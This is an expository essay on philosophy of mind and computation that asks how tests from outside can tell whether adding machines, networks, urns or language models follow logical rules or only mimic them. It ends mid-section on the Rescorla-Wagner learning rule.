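# Can simple mechanisms imitate logical inference, and how could one tell?

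## What it is to follow a rule, and to behave as if one did

Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists distinguish between following a rule and merely conforming to one. A planet's path around the sun fits an equation. An astronomer can use the equation to predict where the planet will be, but nothing in the planet stands for the equation. A tax clerk's figures also fit a rule, but he produces them by looking the rule up on a page and applying it to the income on a form. If the rule on the page were different, his figures would be different too. Only the clerk's behaviour comes about through a representation of the rule, meaning something that stands for it, in this case a line of print.

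The same distinction applies to anything that gives the answers that logic or arithmetic requires, whether an adding machine, a dog, a child or a language model. It may reach those answers by logical steps, or by some other process whose results happen to agree with logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recounts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer complained of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps anyone who wants to beat the program, but the program contains no instruction with that meaning. Dennett aimed the example at Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) held that thinking takes place in an inner language of symbols. Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system operates on from the rules by which it operates. The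 chess program explicitly represents the positions on the board but never consults a rule about the queen, so nobody should expect to find one written inside it. Similarly, few people look up a rule of inference before drawing a conclusion. *The Best Game in Town*, a recent defence of Fodor's hypothesis by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, likewise treats the rules of logical inference as procedures built into the mind's architecture.

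So a system can follow a rule of logic without stating it anywhere, as long as its steps operate on representations, which the planet doesn't have. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the point with a river in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a river fails to count as a cognitive system only because it can't meet many different goals in many different circumstances. They reply that anyone can credit a river with plenty of goals, such as getting halfway to the sea, then half the remaining way, and so on. A river differs from a person, they argue, because no states representing goals help to cause what it does.

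Deductive inference draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if whales are mammals and Moby Dick is a whale, then Moby Dick is a mammal. Inductive inference draws an expectation or a general rule from observed instances. A clerk who has seen a firm pay late eleven months in a row expects it to pay late in the twelfth, but he may be wrong. Deduction suits machines because its validity depends on form. A logician can define expressions by their shapes alone and state rules that refer only to those shapes. If he chooses the rules well, a machine that applies them will draw true conclusions from true premises without using the expressions' meanings.

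### Symbols, lengths and weights

A system follows a symbolic rule when it produces an answer by discrete steps that operate on the form of expressions, whatever their content. The physical marks that make up the expressions are arbitrary; *The Symbol Grounding Problem* lists scratches on paper, holes on a tape and events in a digital computer. One of the simplest logical steps is to infer "p" from "p and q". On the symbolic account, a single mechanical operation detaches the first half of the expression, and it works equally on "m and n" or any other pair.

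Other rules need variable binding, which means temporarily assigning a particular item to a general role. The rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" has two variables. To apply it to "if the alarm rings, the door locks" and "the alarm rings", a system must assign "the alarm rings" to P, keep that assignment across both premises, assign "the door locks" to Q, and then clear both assignments before the next argument. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call the underlying property role-filler independence. For example, the role of lover is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", even though different people fill it, and John is the same person in both roles.

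An analogue mechanism computes with continuous quantities, such as lengths or strengths, that stand for the quantities in the problem. A good example is the polar planimeter, a nineteenth-century instrument for finding the area inside a closed outline. van der Salm (2018), in *A Mathematical Explanation of the Polar Planimeter of Jakob Amsler-Laffon*, counts it among the earliest realisations of analogue computation. It has two hinged arms. The user pins the free end of one arm to the paper, outside the shape, and runs the tip of the other arm once around the outline. A small wheel on this tracer arm turns when the arm moves sideways and slides without turning when the arm moves lengthwise. Once the tip is back at its starting point, the area follows from a formula in *How Planimeters Work*:

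A = *l* × *s*

where *l* is the length of the tracer arm and *s* is the net distance the wheel has rolled.

The instrument works because a rod of length *l* that moves sideways through a distance *s* sweeps out an area *ls*. Along one side of the outline, the arm sweeps over area both inside and outside the shape. On the way back it sweeps the outside area again in the opposite direction, which turns the wheel back by the amount that area had added. The arm also sweeps area by swinging, but it ends at the angle where it started, so the swings cancel. (If the pin is inside the shape, the arm makes a full turn and the user has to add a constant.) The maker has built the multiplication by *l* into the markings on the scale, and the instrument never measures two sides of the shape and multiplies them.

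In *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, the psychologist Sverker Runeson (1977) used the planimeter as his model of a "smart" mechanism, which does one job quickly and reliably by exploiting fixed features of that job. He contrasted it with "rote" mechanisms, such as a ruler plus arithmetic, which combine many simple, general-purpose parts under a program and can take on a new task when the program changes. *"Smart" perceptual mechanisms* (2010) adds that getting a length out of a planimeter would take an absurd amount of computation, so which quantity counts as simple depends on the instrument. Runeson suggested that perception might work as a smart mechanism does. *Runeson on rote versus smart mechanisms* (2010) doubts this, because neural circuits look rather like rote devices, with their organisation in the connections. It also argues that "specialised" needs a clearer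 definition, since it is implausible that vision is specialised for finding fruit and nearly a tautology that it is specialised for seeing. Whether or not eyes work this way, the planimeter shows that a device can deliver the value of a formula, for shape after shape, without going through the steps a person would use to calculate it.

A connectionist network, also called a neural network, consists of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the activity arriving from other units and changes its own activity in response. Every connection has a numerical weight that strengthens, weakens or reverses the activity it passes on. Training adjusts these weights. In the usual method, backpropagation, a computer compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes a rule into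 the network. Yet even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were critics of the approach, accepted that networks can show rule-like regularities in their behaviour and can implement almost any mapping from inputs to outputs. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a system contains symbols.

### The dispute of 1988

Networks of this kind became popular in the 1980s as a rival to the older view that the mind manipulates symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper was the best-known attack on them. Its central claim is that thought is systematic, meaning that abilities come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and anyone who can infer p from "p and q" can infer m from "m and n". We would expect such families if thoughts have parts that recombine and if inference applies one operation to every expression of the right form.

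The argument allows that a network can be systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the complaint is that one can build a network that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but can just as well build one that represents only the first. Nothing about networks as such therefore explains why all the minds we find are systematic. Connectionists must then either leave this regularity unexplained or add structured symbols and operations on them, which makes their network a way of building the classical machine.

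Critics have attacked almost every step of the argument. Some deny that people are as systematic as it requires. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for instance, point out that human reasoning departs from the norms of deduction more than we would expect if it followed rigid mechanical rules. Others look for a different explanation of systematicity, such as the evolutionary pressure on animals to keep track of objects and their changing properties.

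Smolensky's alternative was to describe networks at a "subsymbolic" level, where the activities of many units, rather than a single symbol, represent a concept. Berkeley, in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, quotes him as saying that subsymbols "participate in numerical - not symbolic - computation". A single step in a symbolic program, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that subsymbols are still representations, only more fine-grained ones.

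Smolensky later tried to show how a network could have structured representations without having symbols as literal parts. Suppose that one list of numbers stands for John, another for Mary, and two more for the roles of lover and beloved. Multiply each person's list by the list for his or her role, in the operation mathematicians call a tensor product, and add the results:

John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ beloved

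The sum is a single pattern of activity. With suitable role lists, a further operation can recover who fills each role, but neither name is a separate part of the pattern. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin granted in 1990 that this was structure "in an extended sense" but denied that it could explain systematic inference. David Chalmers and others replied that networks can carry out structure-sensitive operations on such patterns directly. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues side with Fodor, arguing that the original elements lose their identity when they are combined. The philosopher Murat Aydede is more conciliatory and regards these patterns as one more physical form that symbolic structure can take.

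Aydede's view is close to a third possibility, that a network implements symbols. A desktop computer manipulates symbols even though it is made of transistors that pass voltages to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could do so too, and leading connectionists did not dispute it. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, thought that further progress with networks might require "reimplementation rather than rejection of the symbolic level". On this view, one cannot tell whether a system manipulates symbols just by pointing to the weights inside it. One has to find out what process the weights carry out.

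The argument has shifted since then because the networks have changed. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that large modern networks now combine known parts in new ways about as well as people do, judged by the same empirical standards, though small changes of wording can still disrupt their performance. They conclude that the old argument no longer shows that human minds are symbolic in a way that networks are not. They also stress that these networks were trained on material produced by symbolic systems, including language. They guess that today's networks fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them.

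### What counts as a symbol

Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "symbol". Vera and Simon (1993) define a symbol as any pattern that can designate or denote something, and Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, give a similarly broad definition. Vera and Simon therefore counted even ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle by camera, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that this forced ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent". They agree that a symbol must denote something, but also require it to have combinatorial power, roughly the ability to form part of larger structured expressions.

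Two people could agree on every fact about a unit in a network and still disagree about whether the network reasons with symbols, because they define "symbol" differently. Berkeley considers a unit in a network trained on logic problems, whose level of activity indicates the connective in the premise, with one level for "or" and another for "if". That activity is a symbol by Vera and Simon's definition, but by Touretzky and Pomerleau's it is a representation and not a symbol.

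The narrower definition is better for separating symbolic mechanisms from their rivals. The broad one includes even a planimeter's wheel, because the wheel's angle denotes an area. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* notes that if every signal is a symbol, the claim that intelligence depends on symbols amounts only to the claim that intelligence can be digitised.

### Same answers, same procedure

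Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. A clerk who adds two numbers column by column, carrying digits, is weakly but not strongly equivalent to a colleague who looks up the sum in a large enough printed table.

The terms go back at least to Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974), in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*, but readers now tend to associate them with Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author. Since Pylyshyn takes cognition to be computation, he wants a model of the mind to match it at the level of the program. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a discussion archived at the University of Southampton in 2001, explains that internal states must then correspond, though the hardware may differ. A student in the same archive, in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*,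 objected that a chess machine would have to run exactly the same algorithm as a human player, which would rule out most AI as a model of thinking. The reply added the qualification "Except as a first approximation".

A black box is a system that investigators study only through its inputs and outputs. They can never try every input, so even a claim of weak equivalence goes beyond what they observe. In particular, the system may be using a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on familiar cases by relying on a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer. A student who calls an argument valid whenever its conclusion sounds true will do well as long as the valid arguments in his exercises have true conclusions. A teacher can detect this shortcut by setting valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Researchers call such a test out-of-distribution when its inputs differ systematically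 from those used in training.

### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a comma. To produce text, a program takes a token that the model rates as likely, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result.

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that keep a list of numbers for each position in the text. An attention head is a component that carries information between positions. For a given position, it scores the relevance of each earlier position and brings in information mainly from those with the highest scores. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to how a conventional computer looks up an address in memory.

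Researchers can inspect the inside of a model of this kind if they have its weights. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers make a causal intervention, changing part of the internal activity and observing how the output changes. They may remove a component's contribution (ablation) or insert activity recorded while the network was processing a different text (patching). A circuit is a set of components that researchers propose as the cause of a particular behaviour. Even when a circuit is well supported, it may be unclear whether the network implements a rule, because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, researchers still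 need a theory of when one type of system implements another.

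## What tests from outside can settle about a sealed adding machine

Three sealed boxes stand on a desk. Each has keys for entering two whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a window that shows their sum, but the mechanisms inside differ.

The carrying box adds the way children learn to at school. For 358 + 267, it starts on the right with 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column it gets 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1. It finishes with 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the window shows 625.

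The table box looks up sums instead of calculating them. Its maker worked out every sum in advance and stored the answers in a grid, with a row for each possible first number and a column for each possible second number. To add 358 and 267, the box shows the entry in row 358 and column 267. The grid has 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or one million.

The ruler box contains two rulers, one above the other, each marked at every whole number. To add 358 and 267, it slides the upper ruler until its zero is above 358 on the lower one. The answer is the mark on the lower ruler nearest to 267 on the upper one, which is 625. Like the planimeter, the box is an analogue mechanism, since it adds lengths.

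As long as the boxes work properly, they are weakly equivalent over this range. A tester could check the answers to all million sums on each box and still not know which was which, so she has to look at something besides whether the answers are right.

### Time, mistakes and size

She could start by timing the boxes. Suppose the carrying box needs a little extra time for each carry. The sum 250 + 249 = 499 involves no carries, but 251 + 249 = 500 involves two. The numbers are almost the same and both answers have three digits, so the ruler box moves its slide only one mark further and the table box goes only one row further down. If a box is clearly slower on the second sum, and the same happens with many similar pairs, it is probably carrying.

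The absence of a delay is weaker evidence. Charles Babbage designed a mechanism for his Analytical Engine that performed all the carries at once, and many electronic adders wait long enough for the slowest possible sum. A box built in either way carries digits but takes the same time for every sum. A table box also takes the same time for every sum if it goes straight to the right entry, but if it searches the grid from the top, later rows take longer. To predict the timing, the tester therefore needs an assumption about how long each step takes, as well as one about whether the box carries or uses a table.

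Mistakes can reveal more than correct answers. If the carrying box loses the carry from the units column, the machine shows 615 for 358 + 267, which is 10 too low. If it loses the carry from the tens column, the machine shows 525, which is 100 too low. Either way, the machine still gets 321 + 456 right, because that sum has no carries.

A ruler box in poor condition is more likely to show 624 or 626. If heat has lengthened its upper ruler by 0.4 per cent, the mark for 800 is 3.2 units too far along, and the box shows 903 for 100 + 800. If the tester enters the same numbers in the other order, the upper ruler contributes only 100, so the error is 0.4 of a unit and the nearest mark is still 900. A misprint in the table box affects only one entry. The box might show 921 for 358 + 267 every time but give the right answer for 358 + 268, and even for 267 + 358.

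A table preserves its compiler's mistakes. If the compiler did the sums by hand and sometimes forgot to carry, the table box will give some answers that are 10 or 100 too low, as a box with a worn carrying mechanism does. The tester can still tell the two apart by trying more sums, because a worn mechanism tends to lose the same carry in sum after sum, while the compiler's slips affect only the entries where they were made.

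She can also try numbers that the maker did not plan for, such as four-digit numbers, if the keys accept them. The table box can't add 1,004 + 7, because it has no row for 1,004. The ruler box can, because its lower ruler has to reach 1,998 to show the largest answers, but it can't add 7 + 1,004, because its upper ruler stops at 999. If the carrying box has a fourth column, it will handle it exactly as it handles the other three. If not, it will fail too, so failure outside the planned range is poor evidence for a table.

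Correct answers far outside the range are much better evidence against a table. Suppose a box of the same size correctly adds 20-digit numbers. A complete table would need 10<sup>20</sup> rows and 10<sup>20</sup> columns, or 10<sup>40</sup> entries. Even if each entry were a single carbon atom, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes, and leaving out duplicates, such as 358 + 267 when 267 + 358 is already listed, would only halve that. A single ruler with marks one atom's width apart would be about 10 million kilometres long, roughly 26 times the distance to the Moon. A big enough table would give the same answers, but the tester can exclude both mechanisms because neither would fit inside the box.

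The box might still contain a partial table, with just the sums that people are likely to try. The tester can guard against this by choosing numbers at random after the maker has sealed the box. If the table covers a fraction *f* of all possible sums, the chance that it covers *n* random ones is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a table that covers half of them, the chance falls below one in a million after twenty sums. A table that fits on a desk would cover far less than half, so a couple of sums would be enough. The tester also has to make sure that the box isn't sending the numbers by radio to a larger machine elsewhere.

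Size can't rule out a small table that the box reuses. A table of single-digit sums needs only 100 entries, or 200 with separate entries for columns that receive a carry. A box that looks up each column in this table and passes the carry along can add numbers of any length. It is part table box and part carrying box, and most people who learnt their sums by heart add the same way.

No choice of sums can reveal everything about the mechanism inside an adding machine. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this limit with two gearboxes, each with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. One contains three gears and the other five, but the wheel responds to the crank in the same way in both, so data about cranks and wheels can't distinguish them. But if the wheel's movement never depends on what the crank did earlier, the gearbox probably contains no flywheel,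 or only one too small or too isolated to matter. A tester can check whether an adding machine's earlier sums affect it by entering 358 + 267 after many different sums and seeing whether the answer or the response time changes.

The essay also recounts a case where someone used outside data to infer internal structure. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. In 1979 E. T. Jaynes worked out from these that the white die was slightly shorter between the 3 and the 4 than along its other two axes, and that the hollows for the pips had shifted its centre of mass. Besides the rolls, he needed some knowledge of dice, such as which faces are opposite each other, and a guess about which cut is hardest for a die-maker to get even.

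### Identifying a machine from its outputs

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward Moore worked out precisely how much a tester has to know in advance about a machine with a finite number of internal states. A machine's state is everything about its present condition that affects what it will do next. Each input either changes the state or leaves it the same, and the output depends on the state.

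An adding box fits this description if the tester enters one column at a time, starting from the right. Between columns the box has to retain only whether there is a 1 to carry, so it can manage with two states, "carry" and "no carry". (Moore's definition makes the digit in the window part of the state as well, which gives twenty.)

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have responded identically. If a tester enters a million columns and stops, she cannot distinguish the box from one that works the same way but also counts the columns and shows 7 for every column after the millionth. Testing two million columns would rule out that second box, but not one that counts further before it starts showing 7.

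A counter needs extra states, however, and this is why a known limit on the number of states changes the result. If the tester knows that the box has at most *n* states, only a finite number of machines are possible. Each state needs an output and, for every input, a next state. With *m* possible inputs and *p* possible outputs, the number of ways to fill in this description is

*n*<sup>*nm*</sup> × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

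The tester can list all these machines, pick two that behave differently, find a sequence of inputs on which they differ, and enter it into the box. A sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs is always long enough to tell them apart. Each trial eliminates at least one candidate, and she continues until all the remaining candidates behave alike.

Besides the limit on states, the tester must know which inputs the box accepts, and the box must always respond the same way to the same input in the same state. She also needs a reset button or a supply of identical boxes, so she can start each trial from the same state. Moore showed how to manage with a single box and no reset if the machine can get from any state to any other. Without that condition, pressing the wrong key once might make some states permanently unreachable.

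The method is also impractically slow. Ten states, two inputs and two outputs give about 10<sup>23</sup> candidates, and a memory of only 100 on-off switches has about 10<sup>30</sup> states. Even a tester who finishes has identified only the box's behaviour, because Moore counts machines as the same if no experiment could tell them apart. The two-state adder might still contain either toothed wheels or the 200-entry table.

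The computer scientist Dana Angluin found a way to avoid the enormous list. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), she let the learner ask two kinds of question, which are defined in the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and sees how the machine responds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an input on which the description is wrong. Angluin's machines only accept or reject a string of symbols, but the method also works for a box that shows digits.

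Suppose the learner has an adding box with a reset button. She enters the column 0 + 0 and sees 0. Then she resets the box and enters 5 + 5 followed by 0 + 0, and this time 0 + 0 produces a 1. Since the same column gave different results, the box must have been in a different state each time. She uses the two histories, "nothing yet" and "5 + 5", to stand for these states.

Next she extends both histories by every possible column and observes how the box responds afterwards. After 3 + 4 it behaves like a fresh box, and after 9 + 8 it behaves as it did after 5 + 5. When no extension requires a new state, she can describe a complete machine, and she submits the description to the teacher.

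Suppose the box has a hidden defect and drops the carry after forty carries in a row. The learner's two-state description agrees with everything she has tried, but the teacher replies with a long sum on which it fails. She works through the beginnings of that sum, finds histories she had wrongly treated as the same state, separates them, and submits a new description. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states requires at most *n* proposals. The total number of questions grows as a polynomial (roughly, a fixed power) in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, far more slowly than Moore's list.

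Real boxes do not come with such a teacher. To confirm a description, the teacher would have to know how the box responds to every possible input, and a person who knew that would have little reason to test it. Pressing keys answers only membership queries, and infinitely many machines are consistent with any finite set of those answers.

Testers usually make do with random inputs instead. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) compares equivalence queries with learning from random examples, which aims for a description that is probably almost right. If a description is wrong about more than one sum in a thousand, the chance that it agrees with the box on 3,000 random sums is below 5 per cent. This guarantee applies only to sums drawn in the same way as the test sums, and it does not rule out rare faults. Only about one in thirty billion random forty-column sums carries in every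 column, so random testing would almost certainly miss the defective carry.

A known limit on the number of states could also replace the teacher, but with 100 possible columns and 39 states still undiscovered, the tester might have to try 100<sup>39</sup>, or 10<sup>78</sup>, sequences. Someone who suspected that the box worked by carrying could instead find the defect in minutes by adding 1 to a long row of nines, because that sum would put the most strain on a carrying mechanism.

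### Block's table and Kripke's "quus"

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table box for conversation. Its makers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as an intelligent person for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

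One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even if each speaker had only ten sensible things to say at every turn, a conversation of forty turns would require 10<sup>40</sup> entries, as many as the table for 20-digit sums. Block accepted this, but he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition also has to be right about cases that are merely conceivable. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later argued from the same numbers that, since no table of that size could exist, a machine that passes a long enough test must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This is compatible with Block's argument because Shieber's conclusion covers only machines that actually exist.

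Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a puzzle about addition. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus" that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. The woman now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. Because all her past sums fit both functions, a sceptic claims that she has always meant quus by "plus" and should have answered 5.

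A tester can rule out Kripke's quus by entering 68 + 57, but there will always be a similar function that departs from plus somewhere above the largest number tested. This resembles Moore's result. The tester can still reasonably prefer the simpler hypothesis that the box adds, since a quus box would need something extra inside to change its behaviour at 57.

This doesn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who asks what fact there is about what the woman meant, not how anyone could discover it. He lets her appeal to everything in her mind as well as to her behaviour. If she replies that adding is a kind of counting, he asks how she knows she didn't mean "quount" by "count". If she replies that she is disposed to answer 125, he points out that she has no such disposition for numbers too long for her to take in, and that she is also disposed to make mistakes. He wants to know what she ought to answer,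 and a disposition only determines what she will answer.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that dispositions can cover very long sums, because a person is disposed to carry out each small step and a long sum only repeats those steps. That deals with the length of the numbers, but mistakes are harder to handle. To exclude them, one has to say which steps are mistakes, and this seems to require the rule that the dispositions were supposed to determine.

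Tests from outside can help establish what process produces a machine's answers, but not which rule the machine was supposed to follow. A carrying box with a three-digit window shows 000 for 999 + 1. It may be adding and running out of room, or it may be correctly performing the kind of addition in which 1,000 counts as 0, as a car's mileage counter does. Both descriptions fit the box's wheels and every answer it will ever give. People choose between them by considering what the maker wanted.

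### The form of a mental representation

Psychologists had a similar argument about mental images. In experiments that Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard published in 1973, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright, which suggests they were turning a picture of it in their minds. Zenon Pylyshyn and others held that the mind stores abstract descriptions instead, something like a list of the letter's lines and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between the two views, although he had earlier defended the descriptive one.

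His argument includes a recipe for mimicry. Suppose that a picture model has an operation *E* that encodes the letter as a picture, an operation *T* that turns the picture by a small angle, and an operation *D* that uses the upright picture to decide on a response. Let *f* translate each picture into a description, and *f*<sup>−1</sup> translate the description back into the picture. A descriptive model can then use these operations, which one reads from right to left:

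*E*\* = *f E*

*T*\* = *f T f*<sup>−1</sup>

*D*\* = *D f*<sup>−1</sup>

To turn the letter, the mimic translates the description into a picture, turns the picture, and translates the result back into a description. It goes through a state corresponding to each state of the original and gives the same responses. If each step also takes as long as the corresponding step in the original, the reaction times are the same too.

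The recipe works only if the translation is one-to-one, a machine can compute it in both directions, and the mimic is fast enough to fit three operations into the time of one. Anderson thought the third condition seldom mattered in practice, because there is usually a simpler mimic. In a description, turning the letter only means changing the number that gives its angle, and he thought changing that number slowly was no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

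A counting box could mimic the ruler box in this simpler way. To add 358 and 267, it could start at 267 and go up by one 358 times. It would take longer when the first number was larger, just as the ruler box does when it has to move its slide further. If it sometimes missed a count, it would also make small errors like those of a worn ruler. A tester who took these delays and small errors as proof of an analogue mechanism would be wrong.

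Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's conclusions did not follow from his theorem. Hayes-Roth denied that a reversible translation always connects the states of rival theories, and argued that a difference in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. In the ruler box, for example, many slightly different slide positions correspond to the same three-digit number, so translating lengths into digits loses information and can't be reversed exactly. If the tester can set the slide between two marks, the ruler box may respond differently from a box that stores only whole numbers.

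Pylyshyn shared Anderson's doubts about mental pictures but rejected his conclusion. In his view, a psychological theory has to specify the mind's fixed architecture, meaning its basic operations and the resources each one uses, and explain every task with those same operations. This makes mimicry much harder, because a theorist can't speed up an operation to fit one experiment and slow it down for the next. If the counting box takes a hundredth of a second per step when it adds, it should take the same time per step when it subtracts.

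Anderson had allowed for part of this reply. He wrote that knowledge of the brain might rule out the extra speed that a mimic needs, but that nobody had such knowledge. He also thought that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice, and that data could support or refute a representation together with the processes that operate on it. He complained that psychologists claimed support for the representation alone, while "the ground rules change over time and from researcher to researcher". The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can justify firm limits on the processes. Reaction times can count against a type of representation if such limits are in place, but Anderson is right that a suitable process can otherwise make up for almost any representation.

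He still saw a point in testing, because a model that has equivalents can be wrong, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all its equivalents. He accepted that opening the brain and watching it operate on pictures or descriptions would probably settle the matter, but he doubted that anyone would manage this. He considered the physiological evidence of the time, such as differences between the brain's two hemispheres, too indirect to show which the brain uses.

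### From the same performance to the same mechanism

The same question now arises for neural networks, which neuroscientists use as models of the brain. Researchers in this field commonly infer that a network does what people do because its performance or internal activity correlates with data from people. Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that this inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a network does what people do, its results should correlate with theirs, but it doesn't follow that a network whose results correlate with people's does what they do. The same fallacy would be to conclude that it has rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet.

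They compare two clocks with identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. Both tell the time, but nobody can learn how one works by examining the other. They also accuse the field of inconsistency. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network labels it a gibbon. If a good match shows that a network does what people do, this failure should show that it doesn't. Instead, researchers tend to say that the network needs different training or another mechanism.

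The criticism is fair when someone treats a match as proof, but most scientific evidence consists of predictions that came true. A successful prediction supports a hypothesis to the extent that rival hypotheses made the result unlikely. Suppose that a delay on 251 + 249 has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the box carries and a 5 per cent chance if it uses a table. Observing the delay multiplies the odds in favour of carrying by 18. A correct answer leaves the odds unchanged, because either box would give it. The clocks also look identical, but if the owner leaves both alone for a month, the clockwork one will stop. Guest and Martin do not object when a researcher writes that a match "suggests" a shared process that "may" exist, though they warn that readers can easily take away the stronger claim.

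Evidence from outside can rule out some ways that the desk-sized box might add 20-digit numbers. Suppose it gets random sums right, slows down with each carry, and, when it makes a mistake, gives an answer that is too low by 10, 100 or another power of ten. It is too small to contain a complete table of sums or a single ruler. It can't be counting up by ones either, because a large sum could take more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

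The tester can then test for more closely related rivals. One box might work through the digits in pairs, so that 5 + 5 = 10 fits inside a single pair and only a sum such as 50 + 50 produces a carry. Timing these two sums would distinguish it from a box that works digit by digit. A box that converts the numbers to binary would carry in different places, which could be detected with other sums. But someone has to think of each rival before testing for it, and the list has no obvious end. For example, researchers have found trained neural networks that add by methods no school teaches. If toothed wheels and a 200-entry table take equally long over each column and lose carries equally often, the tester cannot tell from times and errors which of them is in the box.

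## Urns and conditioned animals that predict from experience

An urn on a station platform holds one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a train arrives, a porter adds a red ball if it was late and a blue ball if it was on time. After ten trains, eight of them late, the urn holds nine red balls and three blue ones, so a random draw gives red with probability 0.75. If the porter draws a ball before each train, puts it back, and announces "late" whenever it is red, his announcements will change with experience, as inductive inferences should. Yet the urn contains only the two original balls and a count of late and on-time trains.

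After *k* late trains out of *n*, the probability of red is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this formula, the rule of succession, differently. He treated an event's long-run frequency as unknown and assumed that, before any observations, every frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely. A thought experiment based on one by Thomas Bayes shows why this gives the same answer as the urn. A woman throws a ball at random onto a table and marks a line where it stops. She then throws ten more and counts each that stops to the left of the line as a late train. The line's position stands for the unknown frequency, and every position is equally likely.

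Suppose eight of the ten balls stop to the left of the line. Including the first ball, there are now eleven balls on the table and twelve gaps, counting the one at each end. If she knows only the order of the balls and not the distances between them, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. Nine of the gaps are to the left of the line, so the probability that the next ball lands there is again 9/12.

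A statistician who does Laplace's calculation is therefore weakly equivalent to a porter with an urn. After each train, the statistician revises the probabilities of a whole range of possible frequencies, whereas the porter only adds a ball. The starting balls correspond to the statistician's prior assumption. With ten of each colour, eight late trains out of ten would raise the probability that the next train is late only to 18/30, or 0.6. With no starting balls, a single late train would put that probability at 1.

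The order of events also doesn't affect the urn's predictions. If trains are alternately late and on time, a passenger will soon notice the pattern, but the urn's probability of a late train stays close to 0.5. Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident.

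### Learning from errors

Each new train moves the urn's probability part of the way towards what happened. If the probability is *p* after *n* trains, and *x* is 1 for a late train and 0 for a punctual one, the new probability is

*p* + (*x* − *p*) / (*n* + 3)

After ten trains, an eleventh late one raises the estimated chance of lateness from 0.75 to about 0.77, a thirteenth of the way to 1. The fraction gets smaller as the record gets longer.

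In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of the same form for Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event, such as a tone, signals another, such as food. The tone has an associative strength, *V*, which changes after each trial:

change in *V* = learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, food counts as an outcome of 1, and the strength starts at 0. The first pairing adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, which raises the strength to 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 and raises it to 0.36. The third adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.128 and raises it to 0.488.

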